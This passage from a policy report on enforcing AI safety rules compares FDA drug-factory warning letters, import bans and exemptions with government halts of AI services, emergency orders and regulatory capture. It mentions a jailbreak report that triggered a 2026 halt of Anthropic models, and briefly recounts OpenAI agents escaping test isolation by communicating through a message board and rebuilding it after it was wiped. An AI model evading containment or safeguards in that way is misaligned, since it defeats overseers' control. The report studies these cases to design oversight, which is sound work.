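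The gap is wider for closure. Li and Gibbs found close-out letters for only 431 of the 3,678 letters, or 11.7%, after an average of 486 days. Their sample starts with letters from January 2020, so it excludes a letter sent in 2019 and closed in 2024, which is the typical case in the FDA's figures. The FDA's group also includes only factories that had received the worst grade, and many had to rebuild a production process before the agency would return.

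The average of 486 days is a poor guide to how long a new letter will stay open, because it includes only cases that had closed when Li and Gibbs made their count. A letter from January 2025 would have had to close within about eight months to be included, and no letter from 2025 had closed. Since 88% of the letters were still open, the median time to closure was too long to observe yet.

A rough calculation shows the size of the error. If the FDA sent its letters at a steady pace, the 3,247 open ones were on average about 1,000 days old, or 3.2 million days in total. The closed letters add another 0.2 million. With 431 closures, that is one for about every 8,000 days, or 22 years, that letters stayed open. A typical firm does not need that long to fix a fault. Some letters can never close, because the firm has gone out of business or the violation cannot be undone, and the FDA may decline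 to close letters to online sellers, who can restore a deleted claim at any time. Other firms may have fixed everything but never been inspected again. An open letter is therefore poor evidence that a fault remains, and the 486-day figure is a poor measure of how quickly firms correct faults.

An AI regulator could avoid the problem by publishing the share of each quarter's findings that it had verified as fixed after 30, 90 and 365 days. Open findings would stay in the denominator, so a regulator could not improve its figures by closing the easy cases and leaving the rest open.

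### Corrections wear off

A verified correction may not last. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used FDA inspection records to follow drug factories around the world. It found that factories commonly drifted from their own quality routines, some much more than others, and that inspections halted the drift. Mergers appeared to worsen the drift, while acquisitions appeared to reduce it. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand blames complacency, and explains that merging companies are distracted by disputes over who is in charge and by fears for jobs. A factory bought by a healthier company may gain better quality control. Anand did not think the FDA needed to visit every month, because companies could do more of the checking themselves.

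The pandemic was a harsher test because the FDA stopped most foreign inspections while factories kept producing. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis of inspections from 2012 to 2022 by the economist Emily Cuddy and colleagues. In 2022, foreign inspections were still 79% below their 2019 level, and domestic ones were 35% below. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in the worst grade, and both shares had doubled by 2021.

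Much of that doubling may come from the FDA's choice of factories. Those it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as those it skipped. The fall in compliance as the time since the last inspection grew is better evidence of decay. The FDA tries to visit riskier factories sooner, so the ones that waited longest should have been the better ones, and the fall is hard to explain without some real decay. David Ridley, one of Cuddy's co-authors, says in *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, that makers of generic drugs gain by cutting quality if nobody is watching, because they compete fiercely on price.

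Under the FDA's manual, a close-out letter does not protect a firm whose corrections fail later. Officials treat such a failure as serious and may act on it without another warning. A regulator of AI developers could add a surprise check some months after closing a finding, and another after a merger or a large reorganisation of the safety staff.

### When a finding outlives the model

AI products change faster than factories. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Google model releases in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, or about one every 16 days. At that pace, a company would release 11 more models in the 183 days that the FDA takes to send a drug factory a warning letter. If a warning letter about an AI model took as long, the model might have few users left when the letter arrived, and its successors might have the same fault.

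Whether a correction carries over to the next model depends on where the company made it. A filter that runs separately from the model can protect the next one too, if someone switches it on. A correction made by further training exists only in the model that was trained, so the company may have to repeat the training and testing for each new model. Changes to a company's procedures last longer. OpenAI, for example, extended its internal monitoring after an outside review in 2026.

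Hosted AI models are also easier to check than drug plants in one respect, because testers don't have to travel to them. In June the US government tested Anthropic's repaired safeguards and lifted its order within 18 days. This was a single case, with a whole company and several agencies working on it, but it suggests that verification can be done in weeks when the regulator gives it priority.

### What each day costs

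The harm from a delay depends on how many people use the model and how often the safeguard fails. Suppose 20 million people use a model each day, one in 10,000 of them makes a request that a safeguard should block, and the safeguard lets 5% of those requests through. The model then gives 20,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 100 harmful answers a day.

Suppose also that the regulator notifies the company 10 days after the finding, the company sends a plan on day 25 and makes the repair on day 55, and the regulator checks the repair on day 100. The table compares this timetable with others.

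| What happens | Harmful answers after the finding |
|---|---|
| The repair on day 55 works | 55 × 100 = 5,500 |
| The repair stops only half the failures, the check on day 100 reveals this, and the company finishes the job on day 110 | 5,500 + 55 × 50 = 8,250 |
| The repair stops only half the failures, and nobody checks for a year, so the company finishes on day 430 | 5,500 + 375 × 50 = 24,250 |
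| The regulator takes 183 days to notify the company, which then needs the usual 45 days | 228 × 100 = 22,800 |
| The company limits the model to 5% of its users from day 2 until a working repair on day 55 | 2 × 100 + 53 × 5 = 465 |

Slow verification does a great deal of harm if the repair has failed, but none if it works. The last interval, from verification to closure, adds no harmful answers, though the company may lose customers in the meantime. A regulator short of staff should therefore send notices and check repairs promptly, and leave the closing paperwork for later.

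The table starts at the finding, but the fault may be much older. If it had gone unnoticed for eleven months, as Anthropic's filter gap did, it would have produced about 33,000 harmful answers before the finding. In that case, earlier detection would prevent more harm than any of the faster timetables.

### Four remedies and what they cost

An interim restriction reduces harm most in this example because it works before anyone understands the cause, but it also disrupts users the most in the short term. Limiting the model to 5% of its users for 53 days takes it away from 19 million people, a loss of about a billion days of use. If one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the restriction prevents about half a case. That isn't worth the lost use if serious harm means a stolen password, but it may be if it means help with a weapon. If the company can separate the faulty capability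 from the rest, switching off only that capability would disrupt users much less.

The FDA often has to ask for such measures. On March 26, 2025 it recommended that Kenil Healthcare, an Indian manufacturer, recall all its unexpired drugs from the American market. According to the warning letter, which Hartmann and Oestreich quote, the firm agreed on April 9 and began the recall on April 24, after the agency had tried several times to reach it. The recall began 29 days after the recommendation and would have begun sooner if the FDA could have ordered it. Even so, it began seven weeks before the FDA issued the letter, so a regulator can try to limit the danger before it finishes its legal analysis.

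A deadline that triggers escalation removes the benefit of stalling. Under the FDA's procedures, a missed date leads officials to consider further action, and a firm may hope they will be too busy to act. Automatic escalation would remove that hope. But deadlines also encourage quick repairs over good ones. In the example, a company that rushed out the half-effective repair by day 30 and completed it on day 110 would cause 3,000 + 80 × 50 = 7,000 harmful answers, more than the 5,500 from a full repair on day 55. The regulator could reduce this risk by accepting an interim restriction in place of a finished repair, and by granting extensions only while the restriction holds.

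The regulator should face deadlines too. Nothing happens when FDA staff miss the agency's internal time limits, and a factory that has finished its repairs can remain under an import alert while it waits for an inspection. A long enough wait would discourage compliance, as a very low chance of release does in Harrington's model. The regulator could publish a list of overdue checks. Lifting restrictions automatically when a check is late would put more pressure on officials, but it would be reckless for a critical finding, because the public would bear the risk of the regulator's delay.

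If the fix is tied to the company, a finding about one model is notice for every model that relies on the same control. Similarly, under the FDA's manual, officials considering a second warning letter take into account that findings about a firm's systems can apply to more than one product, and so may already have given the firm notice. Under such a rule, an AI developer would have to show that the repair works in each model it offers and in each new one before release, and the regulator would not start a new 183-day wait for every model. Correction would be broader but slower, because the developer would have to keep a list of which models use which controls and run an extra test for each release, and one neglected product could keep the whole finding open. Recording progress model by model within the company's file would let the regulator lift restrictions on the models that pass.

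Independent verification helps when the regulator lacks staff or skill. Ridley points out that the US Defense Department and some private health providers already use outside laboratories to choose drug suppliers by quality. An outside tester could repeat the attack that revealed a fault in a model, but a few failed attacks would be weak evidence that the fault is fixed. If the safeguard still fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 3 / *r*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5%, a tester therefore needs about 600 tests without a failure, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The tests also have to resemble what real attackers would try, because a patch may block only the original wording.

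Outside testers need pay and secure access to the system, and a company that chooses its own tester may choose a lenient one. Sun Pharma hired its own consultants for its Halol factory, but that did not keep the factory in compliance. The regulator could choose the tester, charge the company for the work, and keep some of the tests secret so that the company cannot tune its repair to pass them.

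## Halting a deployment

Some halts affect almost nobody but the developer, while others cut off millions of people in an evening. The disruption depends largely on what the regulator stops. A regulator can block a new release, limit who may use a model or what the model may do, make the developer return to an earlier model, withdraw the service, or stop training.

| Kind of halt | Example | Who bears the cost | Does it work on published weights? |
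|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a new release | The FDA's refusal to approve drugs from a badly graded factory | The developer and people waiting for the product | Only before publication |
| Limiting users | Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 | Customers left out | No |
| Limiting functions | Fable 5's block on many cybersecurity requests | Users who need the function | No |
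| Returning to an earlier model | OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 | Users who prefer the new version | No |
| Withdrawing the service | OpenAI's closure of ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 | All its users | No |
| Stopping training | Anthropic's pause of its riskier training environments | The developer | Only for models not yet published |

Blocking a release is the easiest halt to defend because nobody relies on the product yet. Stopping training is not a deployment halt, but it also harms no users. A regulator may need to do it when the danger arises inside the developer's own systems, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from their tests.

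An order that restricts who may use a model works only if the developer can tell which users it covers. The June order against Anthropic led to a total withdrawal because the company could not check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they now need controls that can check it. A regulator could avoid such surprises by asking each developer beforehand which distinctions it can enforce, such as country, age or membership of a verified organisation.

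Returning to an earlier model works only if the developer still runs that model and it doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update within days because the update had introduced the fault, excessive flattery. Reverting the model would not have fixed Anthropic's filter gap, which came from a platform setting. Fable 5 applies this remedy to individual requests. When a safeguard blocks one, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the user gets a weaker answer but keeps the service.

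A halt, like a recall, cannot reach every copy of model weights that a developer has already published. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on the authority to stop AI systems, add that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor. A regulator could still order large hosting sites to remove the files and forbid companies from selling access, though this would deter casual users more than determined attackers.

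### Why a firm may not believe the threat

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to keep a severe sanction in reserve, but it works only if firms expect the regulator to use it. Halting a deployment harms the product's users, and the public blames the regulator for ordering it. Firms can foresee this, so they expect the regulator to hold back.

A large user base does not always protect a firm in this way. If the harm comes from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, both the harm and the loss from a halt grow with the number of users, so the regulator can compare them per person. But if the harm comes from a few malicious users, it may stay the same while the loss from a halt keeps growing. Suppose a halt would prevent an expected $10 million of harm a day and cost each user $1 a day. The halt is worthwhile with 5 million users but not with 20 million. If the regulator switches off only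 the dangerous function, and this costs each user five cents a day, the loss for 20 million users falls to $1 million a day and the threat is believable again.

Regulators will probably halt products less often than they should by this arithmetic, because people who lose a service know who took it away, while people whom the halt saved from harm seldom find out. A firm can add to the pressure against a halt by building its product into hospitals, offices and other companies' software.

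The argument is weaker when users can switch to a rival, when the product is too new for anyone to rely on it, or when the regulator can stop part of it. It also assumes that the regulator answers to the users, which is not true everywhere.

### Banned factories that kept exporting

The FDA is a hard test of the argument, because many patients cannot go without the drugs it regulates. Since at least 2013, it has let banned foreign factories keep sending some products to the United States. ProPublica found exemptions for at least 150 drugs or ingredients from more than 20 factories, nearly all in India. The FDA said it kept no comprehensive list, so reporters rebuilt one from archived copies of the import alerts. The FDA used exemptions most broadly in 2023, when it banned two factories of the Indian company Intas and granted them more than 50 exemptions at the same time. Inspectors had found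 that workers at one of the factories poured acid on testing records.

FDA officials weighed a known danger against a shortage. In 2010 more than 200 critical medicines were scarce, and Congress then required the agency to report every year on how it was preventing shortages. A small group of shortage staff began joining discussions whenever the compliance team wanted to penalise a drug maker. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for most of this period, defended the exemptions as practical because the alternative might have been a manufacturer the agency knew nothing about.

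The agency required extra quality checks on exempted drugs, in some cases by an independent laboratory. Current and former inspectors objected that these checks relied on companies that the FDA had banned partly for unreliable test results. The FDA did not routinely test the drugs itself or search its database of complaints for patterns of harm. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, which mentioned about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused any of this harm, but without tests the agency could not know. The agency also did not tell the public about the exemptions, and its annual reports to Congress did not mention them until a footnote in 2024.

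The shortage of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, was an example of what officials feared. Intas stopped production at one of its factories after a bad inspection in late 2022. Heritage Foundation's *An Rx for the Persistent Problem of Prescription Drug Shortages* estimates that one Indian company had been making about half of the American supply. The FDA declared a shortage in February 2023 that lasted until June 2024, and temporarily allowed imports of unapproved cisplatin from a Chinese manufacturer.

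When inspectors found invented test results at the second Intas factory in May 2023, the company suggested pausing production for the American market. According to an unnamed person quoted by The Business Standard, the FDA advised against the pause because it feared more shortages. If this account is right, the regulator depended on the factory so much that it discouraged a halt the company had offered.

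These cases are good evidence that a regulator holds back when users depend on a product, but weaker evidence that firms exploit this. ProPublica does not show that any company neglected quality because it expected an exemption, and Intas's offer to stop suggests otherwise. The bans did keep out products without an exemption, and the FDA withdrew exemptions once other suppliers could meet demand. Sun Pharma's Halol factory began its ban with more than a dozen exempted drugs and had five left two and a half years later, while Intas went from more than 50 to 24 in about two years. Neither company had persuaded the FDA to lift its bans by mid-2025.

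The FDA also helped to create the dependence. It gave Sun more than 250 approvals for generic drugs from the late 2000s on, while inspectors kept reporting problems at its factories. No law prevented the agency from refusing approvals to a company with a bad record, but Woodcock said it feared lawsuits. Low prices also contributed. The former FDA commissioner Robert Califf explains in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3* that older generic drugs often sell for less than the full cost of making them well, so manufacturers skimp on quality or leave the market. An AI regulator should therefore watch for dependence before it needs to halt a deployment. It can insist on a repair most easily when a developer with an open finding wants to release its next model.

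### Do bad grades cause shortages?

The FDA's caution would make more sense if strict enforcement usually reduced supply. In 2016 GAO found that factories with the worst inspection grade, OAI, tended to have drug shortages soon afterwards. Stomberg's *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity* also linked FDA inspections and citations to higher shortage rates among non-injected generic drugs, though the effect may have been temporary.

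Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, which combined about 20 years of FDA inspection data with shortage records held at the University of Utah. In the 12 months after an inspection, shortages were 77.2% less likely at factories graded VAI, the middle grade, and 96.4% less likely at those graded OAI, according to Koon's *Study* (2025), a University of Illinois news article.

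The disagreement is about whether bad grades cause shortages. A badly run factory is more likely both to get a bad grade and to break down, so bad grades and breakdowns will be correlated even if the grades do no harm. Wang and colleagues tried to remove this effect with an instrumental variable, something that changes a factory's chance of a bad grade but can affect shortages only through the grade.

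In an invented example, chance decides whether a factory gets a strict or a lenient inspector. Strict inspectors give an OAI to 20% of factories and lenient ones to 10%. A year later, 14% of the factories with strict inspectors have had a shortage, compared with 15% of the others. Per 100 factories, strict inspectors give ten more OAIs and there is one fewer shortage, so each added OAI lowers that factory's risk of a shortage by ten percentage points on average. Factories graded OAI could still have more shortages than the others, because most of them are bad factories.

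The method has two general weaknesses. First, the data cannot prove that the instrument affects shortages only through the grade. In the invented example, a strict inspector might also frighten a manager into fixing faults that don't affect the final grade. Second, the estimate applies only to borderline factories, whose grade depends on the instrument. It is little help in judging factories so bad that any inspector would fail them, which are the ones a regulator is most likely to halt.

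The size of the OAI result is another reason for caution. It would cut a 10% risk of shortage to less than 0.4%, which is a lot to expect of a grade that often takes years to resolve. The 12-month window may also miss some of the harm. In the FDA's figures for factories tied to pending applications, the median import alert came 159 days after the inspection, which leaves about seven months of the window for stocks to run out.

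A bad grade does not by itself halt supply. Only 19% of the sampled OAI inspections from 2022 and 2023 led to an import alert. The FDA also exempted drugs from its bans when it expected a shortage, so the low shortage rate after an OAI may partly reflect its decisions not to halt supply. The study still supports giving bad grades honestly. Wang and her colleague Gopesh Anand think that inspections reveal faults and that repairing them makes production more reliable. The cisplatin case shows the danger of a dominant supplier suddenly stopping production.

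### Halts of AI services

Governments have halted popular AI services several times, which is evidence against the strongest form of the dependence argument.

| Halt | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data breach, doubts about the legal basis for training on personal data, no age check | Four weeks | OpenAI met the urgent items on a published list |
| DeepSeek's app in Italy, from January 2025 | Inadequate answers about personal data | The order set no end date | No agreed repairs |
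| New downloads of DeepSeek's app in South Korea, 2025 | Faults in the handling of personal data | Ten weeks | A revised privacy policy |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | 14 days for some Mythos users, 19 for Fable | A new safeguard, government tests and promises by Anthropic |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT in the country. In April the Garante published the changes it wanted. Before the service could return, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give people a way to object, and ask users their age. OpenAI had until later in the year to install a proper age verification system. ChatGPT reopened on April 28. The Garante kept the halt to four weeks by separating the changes that justified keeping the service closed from those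 that could wait.

Users found ways around the order. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found in 2023 that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading internet blocks rose. In a later analysis of more developers, they found mixed effects, with less experienced developers briefly producing more. Losing a chatbot for a few weeks therefore did much less harm than losing a cancer drug, although people have built far more of their work around AI since 2023.

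In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this wholly insufficient and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order did not stop other companies from running DeepSeek's R1 model, whose weights had been published ten days earlier. South Korea took a milder measure and had the company suspend new downloads of its app but let existing users continue.

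The American halt in June 2026 affected Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, and customers could return to those. The halt caused a large commercial loss, but it was a weak test of whether a government would withdraw a model that users could not replace.

*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a rule in July forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI companion apps, even though many users were deeply attached to them. Users grieved, and some suspected that the real aim was to raise the birth rate. Democratic governments may hesitate more to halt a popular product because, unlike China's government, they have to win users' votes. In August 2025, OpenAI gave in to its customers and brought GPT-4o back for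 paying users within days of replacing it.

*Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI's ChatGPT over safety issues* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026) reported the state's request in September. Florida has to persuade a judge, as the FDA must before it closes a domestic factory. But a state need not ask for a complete ban. Scribner (2026) noted in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that states can already restrict who uses AI, what it can do and where people can use it.

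### Voluntary limits

A developer can avoid most of these problems by limiting a model before anyone depends on it. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, so it gave the model only to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in their software. Masnick (2026) thought the decision fell somewhere between great marketing and appropriate caution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That supports some caution, since exploiting flaws is the more dangerous skill.

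The limit gave Anthropic time to prepare. In the month before it released Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against misuse. It also set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those requests and not dangerous functions. Users complained that the filters were too broad. These users bore the burden of a partial halt of certain functions that Anthropic had imposed on itself.

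A company that sets a voluntary limit can also lift it. The company also chooses which customers to trust with access, and those customers may gain an advantage over their competitors. Meanwhile, a rival can release a similar model without any limit. A regulator could make a good voluntary limit binding, as the European Commission can do with a developer's commitments, and require the developer to give notice before relaxing it.

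### Who should be able to stop a model

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, was an early plan for handling dangers discovered after a model's release. It proposed that developers prepare much as companies prepare for cyberattacks, by planning responses, monitoring the model, making corrections when necessary, and then repairing the fault and learning from it. The possible corrections ranged from blocking particular users and limiting how often people could use the model to removing functions and shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* also recommended that developers keep control of access instead of publishing weights, and warn business customers in advance that access could change.

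That advance warning matters to the dependence argument because a hospital that has practised switching to another model loses less when a regulator halts the first one, which makes the threat of a halt more believable. A regulator could require developers to keep an older model ready, and customers in critical services to test a substitute. The main weakness of the 2023 plan was that it left the decision to halt largely to the developer, which loses revenue whenever it halts a deployment.

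Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone outside the company to hold the power to halt a deployment. Under their proposal, an independent team with an employee's access would work inside each leading developer. A pooled fund would pay the team, and the person with the power to order a halt would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. The team could stop the developer from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

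Two of these stops come before the public can depend on a product, which makes them easier to use. Only the stop for agents could affect a product already in use, so the proposal does little about faults discovered after release. A regulator would still need the power to restrict or withdraw live services.

The arrangement would begin as a contract, taking effect once enough developers had signed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad, and that lasting oversight will need legislation. They do not claim to have shown that their measures will work. Three of them disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea.

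They also want proof that a power to stop works. Someone must have used it or tested it under independent observation, and if not, the company should say so. One of their examples is FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe one before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Like the FDA's exemptions, this suggests that having a power on paper does not mean officials will use it on an institution that many people need. Regular drills, in which a developer switches a small share of users to an older model, would at least remove the excuse that nobody knows what a halt would do.

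### Emergency orders and appeals

An emergency order lets a regulator act before it has settled the facts, so it needs a clear trigger. After the June halt, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort those attacks need, and how easily others could find the technique. The jailbreak in the report that led to the June order would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale could be useful to a regulator, but the companies that might face a halt should not decide what score triggers one.

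The order also needs to state its reasons. Anthropic said that the letter it received on June 12 gave no specific details of the national security concern. Without such details, a developer cannot fix the fault or appeal effectively. If publishing the details would help attackers, the regulator can share those details privately with the developer and whoever hears the appeal, and publish the rest. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

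Emergency orders should also expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, so that the official who ordered it does not decide whether it was justified. Interim orders under European competition law can last much longer. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes an order for Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp for up to three years during an investigation, to prevent serious and irreparable harm to the market. Three years may suit an order that keeps services available, but it is longer than the commercial life of most AI models. If the June order had expired after 14 days, the government would have had to justify an extension just as it was letting the first organisations return to Mythos 5.

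Rosenbacke and colleagues also call for a right to a fast appeal. The model should stay off during the appeal if the harm could be irreversible, as with help for a biological attack. If people could repair the harm, the appeal body could suspend the order or reduce it to a limit on users or functions. The body should be able to narrow a halt as well as uphold or cancel it, because otherwise it faces the same crude choice as a regulator with only one sanction.

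Appeals can correct mistaken halts, but nobody appeals when officials wrongly decide not to act, which will be the more common mistake according to the dependence argument. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that supervisors record their decisions not to intervene, for others to review, and publish every override of a stop with a name and a reason. The FDA did neither for its exemptions. Margaret Hamburg, who ran the agency for six years, told ProPublica that the extent of the practice surprised her. An AI regulator that exempts some users from a halt could publish the list of exemptions, test the model itself, and make each exemption lapse unless officials renew it.

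### Conditions for restarting

The Garante published the exact conditions OpenAI had to meet to reopen ChatGPT. The American government published no such conditions in June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Nobody could test a model against that standard, and other developers could not use it to prepare.

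Anthropic made a more specific repair by training a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A condition based on one technique is easy to check but narrow. A better condition would set a maximum failure rate for the dangerous function across many kinds of attack, including some the developer has not seen.

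A regulator should also ask whether the developer has removed the cause of the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents communicated through a message board during tests that should have kept them apart. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the board, but the agents were still able to make another, and did so within days of the tests restarting.

A regulator can often reopen a halted model to a few accountable users while still testing whether the repair is good enough for the public. After the June halt, Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 was the riskier version. That order makes sense because Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were and what they wanted the model for, while Fable 5 had to be safe even with users Anthropic did not know.

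## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. A regulator that chooses its responses case by case gives firms many opportunities to attempt this. Capture can also be hard to distinguish from leniency that serves the public. When the FDA exempted drugs from its own import bans without telling the public, outsiders could not know whether it was preventing a shortage for patients or protecting manufacturers from losses.

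### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler thought protection from new competitors was one of the benefits industries wanted most. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In AI, this kind of capture would mean rules so expensive that only the largest developers could follow them.

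Graduated enforcement is more exposed to the opposite danger, that firms will get officials to enforce good rules weakly. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive capture". They also object to Stigler's method of inferring a rule's purpose from who benefits, because a rule can benefit an industry by accident. Their stricter test requires anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that others could disprove. It also requires evidence that policy shifted from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift.

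Carpenter and Moss point out that a famous letter about the Interstate Commerce Commission shows only what one interested observer expected, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that the railways captured the commission. In the letter, written in 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new commission, predicting that it would come to see things as the railways did.

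Carpenter and Moss accept that their test for capture will miss some real cases. It is hardest to apply to what James Kwak, a contributor to their book, calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if firms had set out to bring it about. That standard is fair for accusing a regulator, but a legislature designing safeguards can use a looser one because it does not have to prove capture before guarding against it.

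Capture is also a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public still gains from having the regulator, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or with a completely new agency. They expect weak capture to be common, and the sensible response to it is to repair the agency.

### Other causes of leniency

At least four other causes can make a regulator lenient.

| Cause | How it leads to leniency | Evidence that would point to it |
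|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Officials trust a firm to repair its faults | Firms that received mild responses repaired their faults, and officials escalated against those that did not |
| Complacency | An inspector stops looking hard at a familiar firm | A new inspector finds more faults at the same firm |
| Lack of staff | Nobody is free to inspect or to write the letter | Delays affect all firms alike and shrink after the agency hires more people |
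| Political direction | Elected officials tell the regulator to hold back | Written instructions, or a sudden change in all cases after an election |
| Capture | Firms steer officials away from the public interest | Firms that lobby receive milder responses than others with equally severe faults, and the difference follows their contacts with officials |

Counting sanctions cannot distinguish these causes. Any of the five could explain the fall in FDA warning letters to device makers, for example. The causes can also combine. If a firm persuades legislators to cut an agency's budget, the resulting staff shortage can also count as capture, because Carpenter and Moss's definition covers influence on legislatures as well as agencies.

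An AI regulator will have too few cases to detect capture by statistically comparing firms that lobby with firms that don't. It will have to rely on documents, such as severity grades that officials recorded before the developer replied, a log of meetings, and notes on why officials chose each enforcement response. If an agency keeps none of these, neither outsiders nor officials can show whether it has been captured.

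### Why graduated enforcement is exposed

Ayres and Braithwaite saw that their enforcement pyramid was vulnerable to capture. Officials need discretion to choose between a letter and a fine, settle much of their business in private, and deal with the same managers repeatedly. These conditions encourage both cooperation and capture. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies, covered a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. All four conditions are likely to hold for an AI regulator. Corruption was more likely in agencies that combined close relationships with regular sanctions, since officials who can impose a penalty can also take bribes to waive it. But Ayres and Braithwaite called the data behind that finding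 highly speculative.

They also added capture to Scholz's repeated game. In that game, a firm gets 5 points for evading a flexible regulator, 3 for complying with one, 1 for evading a strict regulator and 0 for complying with one. Suppose the regulator gets 5 points for being strict with a firm that complies, 3 for being flexible with it, 1 for being strict with a firm that evades and 0 for being flexible with it. Let *a* be the weight the regulator gives to the firm's points and 1 − *a* the weight it gives to its own.

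If the firm evades, being flexible is worth 5*a* to the regulator:

*a* × 5 + (1 − *a*) × 0 = 5*a*

If *a* is the weight officials give the firm's interests, being strict is worth *a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 1 = 1 to the regulator. With these numbers, the regulator tolerates evasion once *a* is above one fifth, so officials who give the firm's interests a quarter of the weight will not punish it. The firm then gets 5 points in every round instead of 3 and has no reason to comply.

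Some sympathy is useful, however. A regulator that ignores the firm's costs gets 5 points for being strict with a compliant firm and 3 for being flexible, so it is tempted to keep demanding more. With sympathy, strictness is worth 5(1 − *a*), which is less than 3 when *a* exceeds two fifths. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture, because both sides gain when officials stop punishing firms that already comply. In this example, the harmful effect begins at a lower value of *a* than the useful one, though other payoffs can reverse the order. They concluded that agencies should train officials to regard harshness towards a cooperative firm as unreasonable and leniency towards a cheat as selling out.

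### A third party with the power to act

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring a third party into enforcement. A citizens' group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Most Australian states had introduced something similar for workplace safety. Elected safety representatives could accompany the inspector, question managers at the closing meeting, read the report, and pursue enforcement themselves if they thought the inspector had been too soft.

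Capture costs a firm more when a third party can also enforce the rules. In the game, a firm that can evade without punishment gains 2 points a round, so winning over the regulator is worthwhile if it costs the equivalent of 1.5 points a round. If the firm must also win over the third party at the same cost, the total rises to 3 points and the firm does better by complying. Some activists may also refuse any offer.

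Firms may also capture the public interest group that monitors the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's position contestable, so that members can replace leaders who sell out and rival groups can take its place. This requires enough people to watch the group, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought a few would be enough, because an occasional revolt keeps leaders honest.

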